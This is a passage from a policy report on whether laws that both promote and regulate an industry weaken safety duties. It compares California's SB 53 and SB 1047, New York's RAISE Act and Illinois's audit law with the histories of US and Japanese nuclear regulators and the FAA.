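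There is little sign that the legislature has appropriated the money the section needs to take effect. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still seeking candidates for all 14 seats in about May 2026 because appointments could not begin without an appropriation. The California Senate Budget Committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, none named CalCompute. The project is also missing from the highlights in the committee's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026). These omissions are weak evidence, since a larger item could include a small sum for the project. The same budget extended a general tax credit for attracting companies at $180 million a year for five years, so the state was still pursuing industrial policy.

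In December, a "CalComputer Consortium" was preparing a statewide assessment of AI computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The statutory report must cover both subjects, among others. The group could be the official consortium or an independent effort, like the research the coalition was already doing. Either way, California does not seem to have started building a cluster.

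SB 53's promotional half needed an appropriation to take effect, but its safety duties did not. The opposite happened in Shenzhen and Shanghai, where officials worked out the subsidies and left the high-risk safety procedures unfinished.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have gone much further than disclosure. According to the Assembly committee, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. Developers would also have had to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

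SB 53 began as a narrower bill and shrank again before it passed. The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main company threshold | More than $100 million to train the model | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Safety obligation | Take reasonable measures against critical harm and do not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish and implement a detailed safety protocol | Publish a framework and comply with it |
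| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Attorney General within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Who could update the scope | A new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
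| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planning consortium | Planning consortium | Planning consortium |

The biggest loss was SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release. SB 53 instead lets a court decide whether the developer filed its documents, told the truth and kept its own promises.

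The penalties also fell sharply. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047's maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat. Those penalties would have applied only when a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas SB 53's can apply to a missing document even when no harm has occurred or is imminent. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek damages and court orders, which would have been far more useful against a developer about to release a dangerous model.

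AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but it is less convincing against SB 1047's duty to take reasonable measures, since what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. The stronger objection to that duty is that a developer could spend a great deal on safety and still not know whether a court would find it enough.

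One amendment broadened SB 53 by lowering the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk. The bill originally set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Almost every other change in the committee's list of amendments narrowed the bill. For instance, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

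CalCompute, meanwhile, hardly changed. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describe it in the same words, with the same need for an appropriation, in the version with audits and in the final law. Something that stayed the same cannot explain why the duties around it shrank. SB 1047 would even have placed its regulatory board and the CalCompute consortium in the same agency, so the stricter bill came closer to a dual mandate than SB 53 did. (A trace of this survives, because the Department of Technology, which will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, is also part of that agency.)

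### Who asked for weaker duties

In his veto message, which the committee reproduces, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of large models, "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. He supported safety rules in principle but wanted them to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

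SB 53 does not resolve the first of these objections. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with very large amounts of computation, and its strictest duties also depend on revenue. The biggest change is that it requires less of the developers it covers. Newsom may have cared more about the cost to those companies than his veto message suggests, or the expert group he appointed after the veto may have made a scope based on computation easier to accept.

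In its June 2025 report, that group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and stressed independent evaluation. The report explains much of the shift from safety mandates to disclosure, but not the later removal of audits, which the committee says were consistent with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group also advised against thresholds based on company size, yet the final amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

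The committee says legislators made those amendments "to address opposition concerns". Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. Even after the maximum penalty fell to $1 million, they called it excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries about internal models.

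The trade groups did want wider coverage in one respect. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model, and they cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what small companies can do. This is a fair criticism of the revenue threshold, but a risk-based law would have had to replace two simple numbers with some measure of risk, which companies could have disputed much more easily.

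Developers were divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous bill. Its letter said the duties would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and would stop developers from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. This support was partly self-interested, since a company that already pays for safety work gains if its competitors have to pay too, but the argument is still a good one.

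None of the objections the committee reproduces is about CalCompute. If the project affected the politics at all, it may have helped the safety duties pass. The University of California, which might host the cluster, registered its support, as did the state's labour federation, and unions would fill three of the consortium's seats. Both could easily have had other reasons. SB 1047 had included the same project and was still vetoed.

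Newsom's concern for innovation is a promotional motive, and he would have had it even without the CalCompute section. Deleting that promotional section would probably not have changed the pressure on the safety duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no provisions promoting AI. The state promotes AI separately, through a publicly supported computing consortium called Empire AI.

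New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and, like SB 1047, prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly committee.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, which they did in 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording close to California's and removed the release ban, but kept the 72-hour deadline. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, the same proportion as in California, to $1 million and $3 million. New York also gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, so the enforcer has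 no obvious duty to promote AI.

Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark with California. Uniformity makes compliance cheaper, but it cannot fully explain the smaller fines, because a company can comply with the same duty in two states even if the fines differ. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with SB 53 as a law that relies on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

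New York's duties therefore shrank in much the same way as California's, although its bill had no promotional section. This is better evidence than California's history alone, because someone could argue that CalCompute made California's legislators more receptive to the industry throughout, and that explanation doesn't apply to New York.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030.

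The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of critical safety incident. This description is based on the engrossed bill, whose wording may differ slightly from the signed law. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on an on-site review and restrict note-taking.

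This fixes one of SB 53's main weaknesses, since an outside auditor will regularly check whether the company followed its framework. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which still lets the developer choose its own safety standards. A company with a vague framework could receive a clean audit for a dangerous model. The state also gets a redacted copy of the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request unredacted records.

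Illinois is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. Under the signed law, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of administering the act. The fees could matter more than the registration, because they give the agency money for staff without an annual budget fight.

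The main provisions of Illinois's engrossed frontier safety bill contain no subsidies, computing cluster or other promotion. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. So in Illinois, at least, a frontier safety bill did not need promotional measures to win votes. California had already shown what such a law would require of companies, which may have helped.

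California has since returned to auditing with two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that they set up a framework for state-recognised AI auditing, including independent verification organisations. Recognising auditors would make it easier to require frontier developers to hire one, though it does not by itself impose that duty.

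### How much three states can prove

The state laws are good evidence that safety duties can be weak without promotional text, since New York weakened its duties without any equivalent of CalCompute. SB 1047 combined CalCompute with strict duties. The state laws also show that a law with a promotional section can give large developers definite duties, with an enforcer that does not promote the industry.

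The state laws offer much less evidence about laws that heavily promote the industry. CalCompute is small, apparently unfunded and aimed more at universities than at frontier developers. A legislature that spent billions on those developers, or took shares in them, might be far more reluctant to regulate them. South Korea's extensive promotion and tiny fines are consistent with that worry.

California is the only one of the three states with a promotional section. It also has the slowest deadline for incident reports, no audit requirement in its frontier law and no higher penalty for repeat violations. The promotional section might explain these differences, but a more ordinary explanation is that California acted first. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. Later legislatures could keep the parts that companies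 had accepted and add to them.

For a statistical comparison, the three laws are also closer to one case than three. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois act as modelled substantially on the other two, and all three apply to much the same companies.

The overlap between the state laws helps enforcement, an advantage Shenzhen did not get from its neighbours. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer would lose a great deal by avoiding them. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. A company that prepares an audit for Illinois can use the same document when someone in California asks how it follows its framework.

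### Federal preemption

Congress could end much of this by overriding state rules on frontier AI, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for national legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on Congress and the courts. In September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text adds that the federal rule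 must require comparable independent audits. A weak federal standard would therefore replace either state's rules only if Congress overrode them.

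## Nuclear power under regulators that also promoted it

From 1954 until January 1975, one US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted civilian reactors and licensed them. Congress then gave the safety work to a separate regulator. Until after the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### A promotional statute with strict duties

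In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private companies to use it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that legislators acted mostly out of fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and much less because the country needed the electricity.

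The act's purpose clause directed the AEC to promote nuclear power "to the maximum extent consistent with" national defence and public health and safety, which made safety a limit on promotion. South Korea's AI act, by contrast, treats competitiveness and the protection of people as parallel aims.

The duties were also strict. The law barred anyone from owning or running a reactor without a licence, and those who deliberately broke this rule faced up to five years in prison. A company needed a permit to build a plant and then a licence to operate it, which the AEC could grant only after finding that the finished plant matched the application and the safety rules. Applicants swore to their statements under oath, and the people at the controls needed their own licences. The AEC could revoke a licence for a false statement or a breach of the rules, and in extreme cases it could take over the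 plant. Anyone whose interests a licence might affect could demand a hearing and then go to court.

The licensing duty easily passes the first five of the test's six questions, and it is far stricter than anything in the AI laws of South Korea or California, where a developer can release a frontier model without approval. A law that promotes an industry can evidently also impose a very strong safety duty on it.

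But the act also required the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would still let it protect the public on reactors meant to demonstrate the technology. The early power reactors came under this rule because the AEC could issue ordinary commercial licences only after it had found a type of reactor to be of practical value. The act did not define how safe a reactor had to be. The AEC judged each application separately and asked for "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk.

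### The 1956 permit

The AEC's promotional aims soon affected one of these judgements. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's own staff were more optimistic because the group had agreed to carry out tests.

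The commissioners approved the permit in August by three votes to one and added the word "conditional" to it. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, only if the committee kept it confidential. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress in June that he would attend the groundbreaking. (The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) places the ceremony itself before the permit, but the date Strauss gave was six days after the vote.)

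The AEC argued that the company still had to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. This is reasonable in principle, but a regulator finds it harder to refuse a licence once a company has spent heavily on a plant it was encouraged to build. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, though nobody was hurt. The experts had asked for more research and had not predicted this fault, so the accident only partly supports their caution.

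Walker and Wellock describe the commissioners as under pressure from Congress, not as indifferent to safety. The Joint Committee wanted faster progress and threatened to make the AEC build reactors itself. Officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be answered than that companies would invest. This fits the multitask model, in which officials favour the results their superiors can see. Because the pressure came from Congress, splitting the AEC would not have removed it.

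### Price-Anderson and the price of insurance

Private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage per reactor. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant it was already building without a government scheme. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that August, added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million.

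The limit was low compared with the damage an accident might do. WASH-740, a study the Joint Committee had requested while considering the bill, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The combined cover was 8% of the property damage alone. Victims gained a guaranteed fund, but companies had less to fear from lawsuits.

The same act also made the AEC's procedures stricter. Senator Clinton Anderson, angry about the 1956 permit, attached three reforms to the insurance bill. The reforms made the experts' committee permanent, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

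This is good evidence that a joint bill can achieve more safety than a separate one. The bargain worked because the AEC and the industry badly needed the promotional half. California's CalCompute gave AI developers no comparable reason to accept stricter duties. An insurance scheme might give them one, although it would carry the same risk of making them less careful.

### Unwelcome research

The AEC had good reasons to want proof that reactors were safe, but its studies repeatedly failed to provide it. The table follows Wellock's account in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

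| Estimate | Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year | Worst consequences | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | About 1 in a million, from a poll of experts | 3,400 deaths | Published |
| Update of WASH-740, 1965 | 1 in 500 by one method; between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion by another | Perhaps 45,000 deaths | Unpublished until 1973 |
| Rough estimate by Norman Rasmussen, May 1973 | 1 in a million | 1,400 early deaths | Persuaded the AEC to let the full study go ahead |
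| Draft of Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study*, August 1974 | 1 in 17,000 | Low in most accidents | Published |

The AEC's regulatory staff recognised that the 1965 figures were useless as forecasts. The agency could have published them with a warning, but it withheld them until a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

The AEC commissioned a study of accident risk from Rasmussen, an engineering professor, partly for public relations. Commissioner James Ramey resisted any estimate of casualties and joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The study was more useful than its sponsors had intended. It put the chance of a serious accident nearly 60 times higher than the commonly cited one in a million. It also traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, whereas regulators had concentrated on large pipe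 breaks.

The dispute over emergency cooling is more damaging to the AEC. By the late 1960s reactors were so large that melted fuel might break through the containment building, so safety depended on a backup system that would flood the core with water. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on this system to the fast breeder reactor, its favourite project. In tests on a small model in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, while its chairman was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder.

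But the model was only nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways. The AEC also acted on the results by issuing temporary rules in June 1971 that forced some plants to run at lower peak temperatures. It later held 135 days of hearings on the rules. Around the same time as it issued them, it proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from normal operation by a factor of about 100, despite the industry's protests.

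The agency also did not simply hand out licences. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%, so each person had nearly five times as many cases. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. An agency that cared only about growth would have hired more reviewers or approved plants faster.

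The regulators' promotional role seems to have harmed research budgets and outsiders' access to information more clearly than it harmed the written rules. Article 32 of South Korea's AI act also keeps safety results from outsiders.

### The 1974 split

The idea of separate agencies for promotion and regulation arose soon after the 1954 act. The Joint Committee's staff considered it after the 1956 permit but advised against it, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory agency to struggle to recruit qualified people. AI regulators struggle to recruit them today.

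Critics of nuclear power later made the AEC's double role one of their main arguments, but the energy crisis of 1973–74 was the decisive reason for splitting the agency. Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing and, presumably, speed it up. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The split therefore served people who wanted more reactors as well as people who wanted safer ones.

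The NRC took over the AEC's licensing work under the same basic statute, but nobody responsible for promoting nuclear power could now overrule it. Because little else changed, this is close to a controlled test of the multitask theory.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area.

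The NRC shared responsibility for the accident with its predecessor, the AEC. The AEC had approved the plant's construction in 1969, but the NRC had issued its operating licence in 1978 and set the standards for training its operators. The NRC also had earlier evidence of the risks. The *Reactor Safety Study* had pointed to small leaks and human error more than four years before the accident, and similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the rest.

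President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician, to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission noted that Congress had meant to separate the NRC from promoting nuclear power, but quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had given too little attention to overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license the next plant without solving it.

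Time's *Energy* reported that the inquiry also found the operators' training had met the NRC's requirements, which the inquiry called "shallow". The NRC proposed to fine the company that ran the plant $155,000, the most the law allowed.

Old habits may explain this, since many of the staff came from the AEC and four years is a short time to change them. The quoted commissioner's remark supports this explanation, though it is only one person's opinion. Another explanation is that superiors can count licensing work. A regulator with no promotional duty still has applicants waiting, and politicians notice delays sooner than unsolved safety problems. If this is right, separating the agencies removes only part of the conflict.

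The changes after the accident were much larger than those after the split. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened operator training and opened an office to study reports from working plants. Walker and Wellock still think the split made the NRC's safety decisions harder to override. They wrote their history for the NRC, which may benefit if its predecessor looks bad, but they are also quite critical of the NRC.

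### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between safety regulation and promotion, so an inspector might later need the goodwill of colleagues who wanted reactors to run.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had defences designed for one of about 6 metres. The water cut off power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it did not give NISA that figure until four days before the disaster.

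Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima disaster held 900 hours of hearings. It found that the relationship between NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports that the inquiry also concluded that long-standing collusion had created the conditions for a disaster that "could and should have been avoided".

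NISA was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it also depended on the company it regulated. Moving it to another ministry would have solved the first problem. But TEPCO withheld its most important calculation for about three years, and it could have done the same to an independent agency unless that agency did its own tsunami research or forced companies to disclose theirs.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new regulator can make old plants meet new standards, and it has used its powers. Fewer than half of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have restarted. In 2024 the regulator refused a restart for the first time, because the reactor, at Tsuruga, may sit above an active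 fault.

The separation is unlikely to account for all of Japan's new strictness, because the accident, new legal powers and public fear came at about the same time. In the United States, the regulator's conduct changed modestly after the country split it without a major accident, and much more after a later accident that led to no further split. The accident therefore probably explains a good deal of the new strictness in Japan.

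The separation has also weakened a little. A 2023 law moved the decision on how long reactors may operate from the nuclear safety law to one that the industry ministry administers, although the regulator must still judge whether ageing plants are safe. The International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) listed safety regulation independent of politics and operators among its main themes a decade after the disaster.

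### Learning from cases that failed

An accident inquiry can usually establish the physical causes with some confidence. The American investigators showed that a valve had stuck and that operators had reduced the cooling water. With documents and witnesses, an inquiry can also show who knew about a danger and what they did. It is much harder to show that a different kind of regulator would have prevented the accident, because nobody can observe how that regulator would have acted.

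Studying only regulators that had accidents creates another problem. Suppose that eight out of ten nuclear regulators are too close to their industry, but that this doesn't affect safety. Countries with close regulators would still have 80% of the accidents, and each inquiry would find the closeness and might well blame it. To learn whether closeness matters, someone would have to investigate regulators that had no accident just as carefully, and governments rarely pay for 900 hours of hearings when there has been no disaster.

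French nuclear inspectors worked under the industry ministry for decades, yet France had no accident on the scale of Fukushima in that time. Japan's Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. These cases show that a company's own decisions can matter at least as much as how its regulator is organised, but they don't show that a dual mandate is harmless.

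Accident counts are also weak evidence of how well the AEC regulated. If each reactor has a 1 in 17,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a country with 50 reactors should expect one about every 340 years. Even if negligent regulation made accidents ten times as likely, the average would be one every 34 years. The AEC licensed private power reactors for only about 20 years, mostly with far fewer than 50 in operation, so it could have regulated very badly without a serious accident occurring.

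The investigators' independence helps less with these problems than one might hope. *Lessons From Fukushima* describes how the prime minister, Naoto Kan, also appointed a government inquiry after the accident and asked it to work independently of the existing nuclear administration. Independence makes a cover-up less likely, but an independent panel still knows that the disaster happened, which makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

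The best evidence about the AEC therefore comes from before any major accident. Vance explained the 1956 vote, and officials moved money from safety research to the breeder, without knowing what would happen later. Records from that time show that promotion influenced particular decisions, but they cannot show how much danger resulted.

### The NRC's new mission

The United States has moved partway back towards the older arrangement. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the use of new reactors. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025, under which it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

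This instruction is weaker than the AEC's promotional duty. The NRC does not subsidise reactors, and a company still cannot run one without a licence. An official could also cite the word "unnecessarily" to defend any restriction that safety requires. Like the "inclusive and prudent" supervision in Shenzhen's AI regulation, the instruction mostly affects decisions where the rules leave officials a choice.

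President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. It also directed the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, which made the agency's independence from the White House look much less secure.

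The deadline may have more effect than the mission statement. Delays were already easy to see, and each missed date now counts as a failure, but there is no record of the questions a reviewer did not have time to ask. Supporters can fairly reply that slow licensing has drawbacks too, especially if it keeps coal plants running. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC said it would continue critical safety work and also "essential progress" on activities in the order. The notice appeared above its web page for Wellock and Boyle's history of the split.

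The order required the NRC to finish a complete revision of its regulations by November 2026. It also told the agency to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected to the 1956 permit, to the minimum needed to fulfill its legal duties. The order could not abolish the committee, because Anderson had written it into law in 1957.

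## Aviation, offshore oil and commercial spaceflight

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether a regulator's promotional role makes an industry more dangerous. Aviation has had enough accidents to measure, and offshore drilling has had plenty of near misses. Commercial spaceflight has a short record, but its statute promotes the industry unusually directly, by barring the regulator from writing most passenger-safety rules.

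A promotional mandate is only one possible cause of weak regulation. An agency may also lack money or expertise, or rely too heavily on companies to check their own work.

### The FAA's duty to promote flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and inspects airlines in the United States. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, a 1958 law required the agency to promote civil aviation and to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety. The FAA kept this dual mandate for 38 years.

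On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included old oxygen generators, which can get hot enough to start a fire. A maintenance contractor had sent them without safety caps. ValuJet was a fast-growing low-cost airline, the kind of company a promoter of aviation would want to succeed. In a February memo, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its operating certificate, but the airline was still flying in May.

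The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a fire on another airliner in 1988, the NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of cargo hold. The FAA had rejected the idea because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit. That decision alone doesn't show that the FAA put promoting aviation ahead of safety, because agencies with no promotional duty also weigh costs against benefits, and presidents have required many of them to do so since the 1980s.

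Congress changed the FAA's mandate five months after the crash, in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. The law still requires the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", although Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* summarises the change as leaving the agency responsible only for promoting safety. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions.

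The 1996 act is therefore a poor test of the multitask model. The model predicts that an agency will do more safety work when its superiors stop rewarding promotion, but this agency's superiors had announced that they wanted it to carry on as before.

### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying became much safer while the FAA had both jobs. Boeing's accident statistics for jets in the United States and Canada show about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two a decade later. Jets were new in 1959, so the first figure is based on few flights, but the long decline is also clear worldwide. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight as follows.

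| Period | Risk of death per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |

Aviation risk roughly halved each decade before the FAA lost its promotional duty in 1996, and it kept falling at least as fast afterwards, with no sudden improvement. The decline also covers many countries with different kinds of regulator, so better engines, navigation and training probably explain far more of it than any one agency's mandate. American aviation might still have become safer sooner under a regulator responsible only for safety.

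The FAA imposed expensive rules despite its dual mandate. In the 1970s, for example, it made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

The FAA also had an outside critic in the NTSB, which has been fully independent of the transportation department since 1975. The NTSB publishes the causes of airline accidents, and the FAA must respond to its recommendations. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep its casualty estimates and cooling tests quiet partly because no comparable body was investigating it.

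Airlines had commercial reasons to avoid crashes. ValuJet's reputation was so damaged after a crash that it merged with a smaller airline in 1997 and took that airline's name. This supports the argument that safety helps an industry sell its product, at least when customers can see the accidents.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a single faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, two decades after Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX later than China, the European Union and many other governments did.

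The main rival explanation is delegated certification, in which people outside the government check an aircraft on the FAA's behalf. A manufacturer must prove that a new design meets the FAA's rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, often employees of the manufacturer, to do some of the checking, and it supervised them directly. Under a system it introduced in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages the members of a checking unit, while the FAA supervises the unit as a whole. Some Boeing employees therefore represented the government when they checked Boeing's work.

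Boeing originally designed its MCAS software to make small corrections in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far and also act at low speed, but key FAA staff did not know about the change. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within seconds. The FAA had handed much of the review of this assessment back to Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

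Delegation explains these events better than a promotional duty that Congress had already removed. But the two causes are related, because Congress had pushed the FAA to delegate more, partly to help American manufacturers win faster approval for their products. It did so again in a law enacted about three weeks before the first crash. A government can evidently keep promoting an industry through its regulator after removing promotion from the regulator's mandate.

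Money and expertise mattered too. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking back the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An agency that can't afford its own experts has to rely on the company's, whatever purpose the law gives the agency.

Delegation was also in place throughout the long fall in accident rates, so it does not always end in disaster. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who may serve in a company's unit, and barred companies from interfering with the unit members' work.

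### An agency that sold leases and inspected rigs

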